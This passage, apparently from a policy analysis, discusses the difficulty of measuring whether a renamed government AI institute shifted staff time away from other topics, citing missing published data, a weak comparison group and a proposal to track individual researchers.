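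As with grants, a topic's share of staff time can fall without displacement. If the renamed institute grew from 100 staff to 200 in the two years after the renaming, the staff time spent on other topics rose from the equivalent of 70 people to 100, even though its share fell from 70% to 50%.

### The missing data

Nobody outside the institutes can do this calculation with real figures, because it requires a yearly record of staff time or spending by topic, which the British government does not publish. Counts of papers and blog posts are a poor substitute.

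The comparison group is also weak. The Canadian institute opened only three months before Kyle's announcement, which leaves almost no earlier period to compare with what came after. The international network began with ten members, so even complete records would give researchers too few institutes to compare for the usual statistical tests to be reliable.

Data on individual researchers could partly make up for this, because there are many more of them. A study could follow the same people for several years, recording their topics, employers and funding, and compare those who depend on a government with those who do not. It would also need their rejected proposals, which funders hold, and the ideas they decided not to propose, which only the researchers know.
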